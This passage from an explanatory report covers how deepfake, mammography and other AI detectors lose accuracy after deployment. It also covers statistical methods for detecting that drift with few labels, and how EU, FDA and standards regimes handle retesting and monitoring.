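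ChatGPT may have led on video because it found existing fact-checks, not because it is skilled at spotting forgeries. Lin and colleagues note that paid chatbots can look up current information online, and outside sources had already verified every item in the test. Finding fact-checks would not help with a fake uploaded an hour ago.

Three detectors from a completed US government research programme did worst on images. One of them classified more than 99% of the fake images as real. Lin and colleagues suggest that the programme had trained them on too few kinds of generator and that maintenance may have stopped when the programme ended. These detectors may have met their original requirements, but a certificate from that time would not show how well they performed in 2025.

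Further compression, blurring or rotation changed the AUC of most academic and government detectors by less than 10%. This does not show that the detectors are robust because, as Lin and colleagues point out, platforms had already processed the files, which probably had little detail left to lose. Liu and colleagues saw the same levelling off after five re-encodes.

### Thresholds and ageing

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports the company BitMind's tests of its own detectors, which it updates regularly. On 814 video clips from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a detector from April 2026 achieved an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial result from 2024. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 24% of the fakes. At its default threshold, it caught 58% and flagged 14% of the real clips. Its developers had had about two years to learn from the generators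 of 2024, so its results on new fakes in circulation could be worse.

Miyachi and Uys's image results show a threshold problem. On pictures collected from Facebook, BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.999 but a balanced accuracy of 90.9% at its default threshold. On pictures from Reddit, the AUC was 0.997 and the balanced accuracy 95.4%. The detector was less accurate on Facebook even though it ranked images slightly better there. Miyachi and Uys describe the Facebook images as heavily recompressed, which may have shifted the scores while leaving real and fake images well separated. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the real Facebook pictures, the detector caught 98.8% of the fakes. Recalibration would solve the problem on Facebook but do little for the video clips.

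Collections that span several years can show how detectors age. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) gathered more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes about misleading images and videos. Both specialised detectors and vision-language models were worse at distinguishing AI-generated images from authentic ones when the images were more recent. Because all the images came from one platform by the same route, this is better evidence of ageing than a comparison between two unrelated benchmarks. However, X may have changed its compression over the years, and its users may have changed what they flag.

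Controlled tests support ageing as the explanation. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that had an AUC above 0.998 on fakes of the time. On fakes made with techniques from six months later, the share they caught fell by more than 30%. Miyachi and Uys compared three dated versions of their video detector on clips from recent generators. AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.936 for the April 2026 version. Only the later versions had trained on those generators, so the difference is evidence that updating helps, but little evidence of how any version would handle the next generator.

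### Who decides what enters the sample

An item enters these collections only if someone suspects it. A fake that convinces everyone is never flagged, so the collections probably leave out some of the most successful fakes. Obvious fakes may be scarce too, since Chandra and colleagues say that people often brought items to TrueMedia.org because they could not judge them by eye. The real items also made someone suspicious, so a detector's false-positive rate on them may be far from its rate on a platform's ordinary uploads.

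The labelling removed more of the difficult cases. Chandra and colleagues discarded every item their team could not confidently call real or fake, and left out images and videos without a realistic face. On a recheck of about a tenth of the data, labellers disagreed on 7% to 9% of items, mostly over whether the evidence was good enough to decide.

Some labels also depend on detectors. Where other sources could not settle whether a recording was fake, Chandra and colleagues required audible signs of forgery and a "fake" result from at least two commercial audio detectors. This dependence, which they acknowledge, may help explain why the best commercial audio detector reached 89% accuracy. Community Notes writers increasingly cite chatbots such as Grok as evidence, so a test based on their notes may partly measure whether one AI system agrees with another.

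Public collections of deepfakes miss those that circulate in private. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that the main harms from deepfakes now come from sexual images made by people who know the victim and from phone scams with cloned voices. Such images often spread through encrypted group chats, and the phone calls may leave no recording. None of the 13 widely used benchmarks that Raza classified covered those images or live calls. Researchers often cannot lawfully share the images, so better sampling alone would not fix the omission.

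Much of what misleads people online is authentic footage with a false description. Chrysidis and colleagues put 76% of the video entries in their collection in this category and classed only 13% as AI-generated. A perfect fake-video detector would correctly pass the misdescribed footage as real.

### Failures that leave no trace

Operators notice some failures much sooner than others. The London researchers saw the problem within about two weeks because the system recalled too many women. If the newer machines had lowered the scores instead, the system would have recalled fewer women, which a busy clinic might have welcomed. The missed cancers would have appeared between screenings or at the next appointment, up to three years later. The silent run included 73 cancers in total, so a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have meant about seven more missed cancers across 12 sites, too few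 for staff to notice easily.

Platforms face the same imbalance, because someone whose authentic clip is removed can complain, but a fake that passes attracts attention only if someone else exposes it. Raza reports that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the known political fakes during the 2024 elections, while deployed detectors exposed few. That record does not show how many of those fakes a detector had examined and passed.

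Nobody can calculate a failure rate from published cases like these, because they do not give the number of detectors in service or the number that failed. The cases are also unusual. Kelly and colleagues found the shift in London because they had planned a study with a review after two weeks, and they published the result. A hospital that switched on a detector without planning a study would have less reason to look for a shift and might have no reason to report one.

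Research on what happens to fakes after upload is also scarce. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) surveyed 212 works and classed 75% as work on creating or detecting fakes and 12% as work on their distribution, origin or removal. Even when researchers test commercial detectors, contracts can prevent buyers from learning how each one performed. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, but their agreements required them to leave out the names, so a platform choosing a video detector could not tell which one had scored 0.79.

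## Tests of methods that detect drift without labels

To notice that a detector has begun to miss more targets, an operator needs inputs that are known to be targets, and those are scarce. Suppose a mammography detector's sensitivity falls from 75% to 65%. A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall needs n confirmed cancers, where

√n = (1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.75 − 0.65) ≈ 11.14,

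so n is about 124. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the operator needs about 15,500 screens, two thirds more than the silent run in London provided. Some of the cancers that screening misses also take up to three years to appear.

A rise in false alarms is much easier to detect. The same kind of test needs only about 800 known harmless inputs to catch a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, and nearly every randomly chosen input is harmless. On a platform where one clip in a thousand is fake, reviewers would have to check about 124,000 random clips to find 124 fakes. Checking only the flagged clips takes less work, but it cannot reveal the fakes the detector missed.

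Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect drift with few labels (correct answers) or none. Some methods compare new inputs with old ones, some monitor the detector's scores or alarms, and some try to estimate its accuracy. Sequential tests can check any of these continuously without raising many false alarms.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a monitor that measures how far an image departs from clean ones:

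1. Damage clean photographs with random chains of blur, noise, compression and similar faults.
2. Train a small network on the object detector's internal signals. It should give similar outputs for different scenes damaged in the same way, and different outputs when the damage differs.
3. Average the network's outputs for clean photographs.
4. In service, measure each image's distance from that average, and flag it if the distance exceeds a limit set on clean images.

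On a standard photograph collection, the distance separated clean images from damaged ones with an AUC of 0.89 for the mildest damage and 0.97 for the worst. The best monitor based on detectors' own confidence scores reached 0.78 for the worst damage and was close to chance for the mildest. Confidence scores work poorly here partly because a detector may find nothing in a badly damaged image, just as it would in an image of an empty street.

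If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 would catch only about half of the mildly damaged images at a 5% false-alarm rate. That is weak for judging a single image but ample for detecting a codec change that affects every frame, because the share of frames flagged would jump from 5% to about 50%. Real weather was harder to detect, with AUCs for heavy snow, rain and fog ranging from 0.64 to 0.97, depending on the collection and on whether training included simulated weather.

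The monitor measures damage, and Becker and colleagues say that it does not predict errors. They also note that a new camera may require a new limit. Until someone sets one, the monitor may raise alarms even if the detector works well with that camera.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to chest X-rays in two NHS trusts. They simulated live use by running two commercial products on stored scans. The monitoring was federated, meaning each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary results. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

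The platform converted each X-ray into a list of numbers with a pretrained network, reduced the list to 27 components and measured the scan's distance from the average. It flagged 78 of 898 scans for exceeding a distance limit, and many of these had poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. Such flags can help staff find bad images, but their number is not evidence of drift, because the researchers set the limit from the same scans, slightly above the 90th percentile of their distances. A limit set this way would flag just under a tenth of almost any collection.

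### Watching scores and alarm rates

Luis and colleagues also tracked how often each product reported each abnormality, using a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence so that a modest but lasting change eventually stands out. They first estimated the chance of a positive report for each scan from the patient's age and sex. Each new report then moved the chart up or down depending on how much better or worse it fitted doubled odds of a positive report than unchanged odds.

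Suppose the expected chance of a positive report is 10%. Doubling the odds raises it to 18.2%. A positive report then adds ln(0.182/0.1), or 0.60, to the chart, and a negative one subtracts 0.095. The chart falls by an average of 0.026 per scan if nothing has changed and rises by an average of 0.031 if the odds have doubled. A second chart looks for halved odds. The researchers simulated 5,000 unchanged runs for each abnormality and set the alarm limits so that about 5% of those runs would raise a false alarm.

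The charts signalled four changes, three for one product and one for the other. Nobody had introduced a known drift or checked the scans against a reference diagnosis, so the signals could be false alarms. The researchers did not correct for running many charts, and 40 charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two signals by chance. The results cover only one trust, because the platform had deleted the other's raw monitoring data after 30 days.

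Alarm rates are also a poor guide to missed targets when targets are rare. If 0.8% of women have cancer, a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 65% lowers the share flagged by only 0.08 percentage points. By comparison, the first readers' recall rate at one London service moved by nearly one percentage point within weeks. When one clip in ten is fake, Case B cuts the invented fake-video detector's alarm rate from 8.4% to 2.9%, a drop an operator could hardly miss. When one clip in a thousand is fake, the rate falls from 1.06% to 1.01%, and a tiny rise in false alarms would cancel the change. Even the large drop disappears if the operator keeps realigning scores to hold the share of alarms constant, as in the label-free correction for mammography scanners.

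Another possible signal is how often users agree with the detector. At each trust, four readers accepted or rejected the products' output on 180 X-rays over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust. At the other, the fitted odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session, enough to raise agreement from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to trust the products, or they may have stopped checking carefully, so agreement could rise even while a detector gets worse.

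### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Many classifiers report a probability that each verdict is correct. If those probabilities are right, their average equals the classifier's accuracy, so an operator can estimate accuracy without labels. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a developer first rescales the probabilities on labelled images until their average matches the measured accuracy. The operator then applies the same rescaling to new images and uses the average as the accuracy estimate.

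*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a method that rescales each class separately and averages several measures of confidence. MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity. For instance, a passed clip with a 10% probability of being fake counts as a tenth of a missed fake. The method was tested on 197 shifts, made up of skin-lesion images from seven other institutions and artificial damage to small photographs. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true figures, in percentage points.

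| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The accuracy estimates are good, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare targets. The sensitivity estimates are typically off by more than ten points, and 124 confirmed cancers would be enough to reveal a ten-point fall. The typical error was smaller, about 3 points, when the task was to outline parts of the heart in scans.

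The method can be badly wrong when a codec removes evidence, because weakened fakes score like real clips and the old probabilities imply that most of them are real. Suppose half of all clips are fake and the invented detector's probabilities were exactly right before the codec change, when its accuracy at the old threshold was 87%. In Case B the true accuracy falls to 60%, but the old probabilities imply about 80%. The estimated true-positive rate is 35%, compared with a true rate of 20%.

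Disagreement between detectors can also reveal errors without labels. If two detectors disagree on 12% of clips, at least one is wrong on each of those clips, so their average error rate is at least 6%. But agreement doesn't show that they are right, because two detectors that rely on the same forensic trace will fail together when a codec erases it.

Another approach is to measure the detector's performance under simulated image damage in advance, then recognise the damage in service. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) tested this on a small person detector in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. They applied 17 kinds of damage to labelled photographs and, for each kind and for clean images, plotted the detector's recall and false alarms at every threshold. They then trained a second network to predict these curves from the detector's internal signals on a single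 image. The second network needs no labels in service, and the operator can use its predicted curves to choose a threshold for each image.

| Threshold | F1, average over 18 conditions | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Set on clean images | 0.641 | 0.148 |
| One threshold for all conditions | 0.654 | 0.285 |
| Predicted from each image | 0.660 | 0.327 |
| Best for each known condition | 0.662 | 0.324 |

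The predicted thresholds came very close to the best possible result, but about two thirds of the gain over the clean-image threshold came from choosing a better single threshold, which requires no monitoring. Recall rose from 51% to 57%, but false alarms more than doubled. When the researchers instead set a limit of 0.1 false alarms per image, the uncorrected predictions exceeded it in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After they adjusted the method on labelled validation images, it stayed within the limit in all 18.

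A simpler method that identified the kind of damage and looked up its stored curve did about as well under these conditions. The prediction therefore seems to depend mainly on recognising damage that the developer has already measured. Becker and colleagues found larger errors far from the training conditions. This approach suits damage that a developer can simulate, such as blur, noise and known codecs, but not video generators that do not exist yet.

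*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method whose estimates mostly fall within 0.1 of the true error rate. The method uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, so an operator has to check whether that mix still holds. An error of 0.1 would also hide the ten-point fall in sensitivity.

### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

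An operator who runs an independent test with a 5% false alarm rate every day has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so they are not valid if the operator stops whenever the results look bad. Sequential tests let an operator check after every input while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

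*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains one kind of sequential test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that something has changed. Each new case gets a p-value, the share of cases so far that look at least as strange. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the money stays the same on average. But if every new case had a p-value of 0.1, the money would grow by 40% each time and pass £20 after nine cases. If the test raises an alarm at £20, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the gambler plays.

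WATCH uses labels. It reweights the earlier cases when the inputs shift mildly, and raises an alarm only if the outcomes still look unusual after reweighting.

With a few labels, an operator can test the error rate directly. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave their monitor one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A larger network predicted the missing labels. The monitor calculated the error rate against these predicted labels, then used the labelled images to correct for the average error they introduced. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and it varies less when they are good.

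They then added more and more noise to the images. The classifier's average error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A monitor using no labels raised no alarm during the test. So the unlabelled images saved about 40 labels out of 800. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would delay detection.

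When the target is rare, even 760 labels are too few to test sensitivity. A random 760 women from breast screening would include only about six with cancer. The monitor also averages errors since the start of service, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. If a detector's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 500 steps to reach 10%.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) proposed a sequential test that needs no labels from service. They trained a second model to predict where the first would make large errors, and used labelled data to choose a cut-off above which most of its warnings were right. In service, the test raises an alarm when the share of inputs above the cut-off has clearly grown. Across artificial shifts in tabular data such as house prices and health records, it caught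 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and years, it caught 48%, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong warnings do not become more common in service. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption, but an operator cannot check it without labels.

Sequential tests can also fail when successive cases are related. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested one on streams of electricity, traffic and weather data. The test's guarantee requires that the order of the data carries no information. On artificial data that met this condition, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. On the real streams, all 135 runs raised an alarm, although the researchers had added no errors. The guarantee would have implied about 7 at most. Some of those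 alarms may reflect changes in the weather or traffic. But when the researchers fed the complete system artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised an alarm. The system's scores therefore broke the test's condition, although the experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible.

The false alarms did harm because they triggered automatic corrections. In one weather run, these corrections made a single forecast error about 12 times larger than it would have been otherwise. Han and Qu studied forecasting rather than detection, but a detector's inputs are often related too, because successive frames come from the same clip and thousands of users may upload the same video on one day. An operator should therefore run the test on a period of normal service and count the alarms before letting them trigger any automatic action.

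### What unlabelled data cannot show

In Case B, the same unlabelled scores are consistent with an error rate of either 40% or 60%. In general, nobody can identify the error rate on new inputs without labels or an assumption about how the data have changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend labelling a small sample when a shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness.

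*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that accuracy estimates commonly assume that the chance of each answer for a given input stays the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes methods that estimate a new prevalence by assuming that each class still looks the same. Case B violates both assumptions. With half of all clips fake, the invented detector's old probabilities would put the share of fakes at 30%, and the operator might conclude that fakes had become rarer when the detector had become worse at finding them. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a quick way to detect a change in prevalence, but it also assumes that the classes look the same as before, so a codec change could set off its alarm.

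Many changes in the inputs do no harm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital that starts to see more young adults. The mix of patients changes, but the system's training data already covered young adults well, and their risk is easier to predict. Berger found that compression can even improve pedestrian detection, yet a monitor that measures image damage might still raise an alarm.

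Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. In another of their examples, a new microbe is especially dangerous to children. The patients' ages do not change, but the system's predictions for children become wrong. A video platform has the same problem when it changes its definition of "fake".

A targeted attack may alter too few inputs for a drift monitor to notice. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of ordinary clips and every attacked one, and attackers upload 100 altered fakes among a million clips in a day. The flagged share rises from 5% to 5.0095%. The daily share typically varies by about 0.02 percentage points by chance, more than twice that rise, so the attack would not stand out even if all 100 fakes got past the detector.

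## What certification and monitoring rules require

Laws and standards determine whether anyone has to retest a detector. They differ in what the test covers, which changes require a retest, when an approval expires and who checks the detector in the meantime. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has detailed rules on all four. It calls a company that puts an AI system on the market a provider and an organisation that uses one a deployer. Most of its duties fall on providers of systems it classes as high-risk.

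### Which detectors the AI Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III, or because it belongs to a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. A mammography detector falls under Annex I through the medical-device law. A fake-video detector that police use to judge evidence probably falls under Annex III, which includes tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence.

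A platform's own fake-video detector is on neither list. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks and pay for independent audits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes those assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms. An auditor may ask about a detector, but neither law sets a test for it.

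Most spoof detectors are probably outside the high-risk class too. The Omnibus lists biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition for outside assessors to examine. A spoof detector that guards a phone does none of these. Pedestrian detectors in cars fall under vehicle-approval law, which is due to adopt similar requirements eventually. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, with its AI requirements due by 2 August 2028.

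As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Under the Omnibus, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems. A system already on the market when the requirements start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A company can therefore keep an old detector outside the requirements by leaving it alone, but redesigning it to cope with new cameras may bring it under them.

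### A continuing duty, assessed before release

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to faults in their environment, and their providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. An unmodified detector could therefore breach Article 15 because a codec changed.

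The article sets no minimum accuracy. Providers choose the measure and declare the level, so the declared figure can hide drift. If a provider declared only an AUC, the invented fake-video detector would still match its declaration in Case A, even though its false alarms more than tripled.

Before release, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against Article 15 and the Act's other requirements. *Article 43* sets out who does it. For most uses in Annex III, including police work, the provider assesses its own system. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the official standards can choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body, which is a government-approved testing organisation. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. Medical devices follow the procedure in their own law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

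Under *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where relevant. It can ask for further tests, and it carries out its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may therefore issue a certificate without running the detector, based entirely on the provider's test clips. The certificate's value then depends on how well those clips match the ones the detector will process in use.

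### Which changes require a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change to the system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining a detector on new fakes could qualify, unless the provider described the retraining in advance and had it assessed. Article 43 gives the same exemption to systems that keep learning in service.

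Whether a new camera or codec counts is much less clear. The Act defines an AI system as something that infers outputs from the input it receives. On a plain reading, a hospital that buys a new scanner has changed the input but not the system. The same goes for a platform that changes its codec, unless the provider sold the codec or the camera as part of the system.

*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports a wider reading. It calls for a new assessment "whenever a change occurs which may affect the compliance" of a high-risk system. One of its examples is a change of operating system, which the deployer often makes. A lawyer could argue that switching codecs is the same kind of change if it pushes a detector below its declared accuracy. But a recital only helps to interpret the binding articles, and this one does not mention cameras or codecs.

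Under Annex VII, a provider with a notified-body certificate must also report any change to the system that could affect compliance, including changes it did not plan but "otherwise becomes aware of". The notified body then decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate. This rule would cover a hospital technician's change to the detector's settings. Whether it covers a new scanner again depends on what counts as part of the system. The rule has no effect if the provider never hears of the change. The parts of Annex VII that Article 43 applies to medical devices do not include this rule, but medical-device law has its own rules on changes.

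Repairing a detector can create new legal duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider and take on the compliance requirements. Under the Act, much the same applies to a deployer that substantially modifies a system already classed as high-risk. Moving a threshold within a range the provider has approved should be safe, but a hospital that retrains the detector on its own scans runs a greater risk of becoming its provider.

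The Omnibus softens this by requiring the original provider to give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

### Expiry dates and the time in between

Under *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III and five for those in Annex I. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. A system assessed only by its provider has no such certificate to expire, so a police fake-video detector could stay in service for a decade without a new assessment if nobody substantially modified it.

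Even four years is long for detectors of fakes, given the decline that Richings and colleagues measured against techniques only six months newer.

A certificate can also end early. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. This rule applies no matter who caused the failure, so it covers failures caused by new cameras or codecs, but someone has to find the failure first.

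The notified body's own checks may not find it. Annex VII requires periodic audits to confirm that the provider maintains its quality management system, but it does not say how often. Testing the detector itself is optional during these audits. The Omnibus extended the audits to products such as medical devices, which the original wording had left out.

Providers are responsible for most of the monitoring. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" and to evaluate whether the systems still comply. Under Recital 155, this should include, where relevant, how a system interacts with "other devices and software", which can include a scanner or a codec. Providers are therefore expected to monitor for changes that the Act's reassessment rules mostly do not cover.

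But the provider may not have the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces. It also does not require correct answers for a sample of inputs, which are needed to measure how many targets a detector misses. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so the details may improve.

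A provider that pools results from all its sites can also miss a problem at one of them. Suppose 20 screening services use the same mammography detector, and each screens 10,000 women a year, 0.8% of whom have cancer. At one service, the detector's sensitivity falls from 75% to 65% after new scanners are installed. Across all 20, sensitivity falls by only half a percentage point. With the same test and error rates as in the earlier calculation, the provider would need about 46,600 confirmed cancers, or 29 years of data, to detect that drop. The affected service has only 80 cancers a year but would need about 19 months to detect its own, larger drop.

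### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies. Its certificates last up to five years, and manufacturers need a notified body's approval for changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues describe the regulation's monitoring rules in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. Manufacturers must collect and review experience with each device for as long as it is in use, gather clinical data to confirm that it still performs, report serious incidents and look for trends in minor ones.

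Incident reports are more likely to reveal extra false alarms than missed cancers, because a missed cancer can take years to appear and someone then has to connect it with the detector.

Hospitals, as deployers, also have duties under the AI Act. According to Cuocolo and colleagues, they are responsible for the quality of the input data under their control, and must watch for unexpected outputs and keep logs for at least six months. The input rule comes closest to covering scanners, because the hospital chooses and maintains them, but it doesn't require a test when the hospital replaces one. A log kept for only six months could also be deleted before anyone discovers a cancer missed at screening.

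The society's recommendations go further than the law. Fourteen experts voted on 13 draft statements over two rounds, and 12 reached the required 75% agreement. The main ones on drift are these:

- Providers should publish baseline accuracy with its margin of error, where hospitals can compare it with current results.
- Providers should review performance data every 6 to 12 months, in addition to continuous monitoring, and present the results to hospitals.
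- Hospitals should collect data through a department-wide system instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it.
- Every hospital should be able to request combined performance data for the devices it uses.

These proposals are sensible, but they are expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals following them catch drift sooner. A six-month review at a service that sees 10,000 women a year would include only about 40 cancers. If the detector found 90% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about nine percentage points. Under the 12 statements, a new scanner does not trigger an extra review, although providers should update monitoring when they add a function to the device.

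Lack of awareness is a more basic obstacle. In a survey by the society, 29% of respondents who used AI medical devices considered themselves familiar with the regulation and its monitoring rules, compared with 10% of those who did not use such devices.

### Changes approved in advance in the United States

American law deals with planned updates more directly. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without seeking new permission.

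Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changes should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can include new sources of input, such as scanners from another maker. This could be valuable for mammography because the manufacturer could commit in advance to a test and a pass mark for each new scanner model, which would make testing new scanners routine.

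The plan permits changes by the manufacturer, but it does not by itself require anyone to test the detector when a hospital updates a scanner. A manufacturer could write such a check into the plan. An FDA clearance has no fixed expiry date. Between submissions, the agency depends heavily on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, which miss the same kinds of failures as incident reports in Europe.

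### Standards and repeated public tests

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing spoof detection, defines two error rates: the share of attacks that a detector accepts as genuine, and the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. Testers report the first rate separately for each kind of attack, such as printed photographs or silicone masks. Separate rates are useful because attackers choose their method, and a detector with a low average rate could still accept every attack that uses one kind of mask.

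ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a method of testing and reporting that sets no pass mark or retest date. Whoever runs a certification scheme or buys the detector decides both. Results also depend on the devices tested. In the fingerprint competition that Orrù and colleagues described, a report on the three familiar phones would not have shown that the detector rejected nearly all real fingers on Huawei phones.

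The standard covers attacks presented to the sensor. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a prepared video into the software, for example through a program that imitates a webcam. The 2024 European specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out how to evaluate defences against these injection attacks. A detector can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a buyer who needs both protections should ask for both results.

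Some public bodies test repeatedly, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does with face-recognition software. Developers submit new versions, and NIST runs them on images the developers have not seen and publishes the results. Because NIST uses the same images for many versions, buyers can compare products and follow progress over the years. But here too, the developer's new version prompts the test. Running an unchanged detector on unchanged images would give the same score, however much the cameras in use had changed.

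### Who made the change

The table compares the regimes.

| Regime | What the assessor examines | What prompts a new assessment | Expiry | Who watches in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notified body | Documentation and quality system, with tests if needed | Substantial modification | 4 years (Annex III) | Provider, with periodic audits |
| AI Act, self-assessment | The provider's own checks | Substantial modification | None | Provider |
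| EU medical devices | Safety, performance and clinical evidence | Changes to the device that could affect safety or performance | 5 years | Manufacturer, with audits and hospital feedback |
| FDA | Safety and effectiveness | Significant changes outside an approved plan | None | Manufacturer, through incident reports |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Errors for each kind of attack | Left to the scheme or buyer | Left to the scheme or buyer | Left to the scheme or buyer |
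| NIST face evaluations | Errors on hidden images | A new submission | None | Nobody |

Under the legal regimes, a change to the product most clearly prompts a new assessment, but scores in the field most often moved because of events outside the product. In mammography, the rules on changes clearly cover an update like the new version of Transpara. In London, Google's system stayed the same but flagged more women, probably because of newer scanners. Under the EU rules, a rise like that would fall under monitoring, and a reassessment would follow only if someone noticed the problem and judged it serious enough.

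This imbalance exists because a provider knows when it releases an update and can apply for an assessment first, but it may not know when a hospital installs new scanner software. The hospital may not know that the change matters to the detector. The scanner's maker knows about the software but has no duty to ask which detectors will process its images. Platforms have a harder problem, since phone makers and editing apps alter their inputs without telling anyone.

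Deliberate attacks do not automatically trigger reassessment either, because an attacker who finds a new perturbation has not modified the product. Article 15 still expects the provider to have measures against such attacks.

### What practitioners find difficult

If reassessment misses these changes, monitoring has to catch them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST collected obstacles to monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. They focused on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning, and several of the obstacles apply directly to detectors.

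Participants said they lacked good data with known answers. According to the literature, correct labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also found it hard to tell when a model had become stale, to establish a baseline, and to decide how large a deviation should prompt action. Article 72 leaves all of these problems to the provider.

Developers, hosting services and deployers each see only part of what happens, and privacy law or contracts may stop them from sharing logs. For example, the developer of a fake-video detector may never see the clips the detector missed, and the platform that holds those clips may not know how the detector works. Participants also complained of weak incentives to report incidents and of the cost of staff and computing. One said that outside evaluations are often "one-off events".

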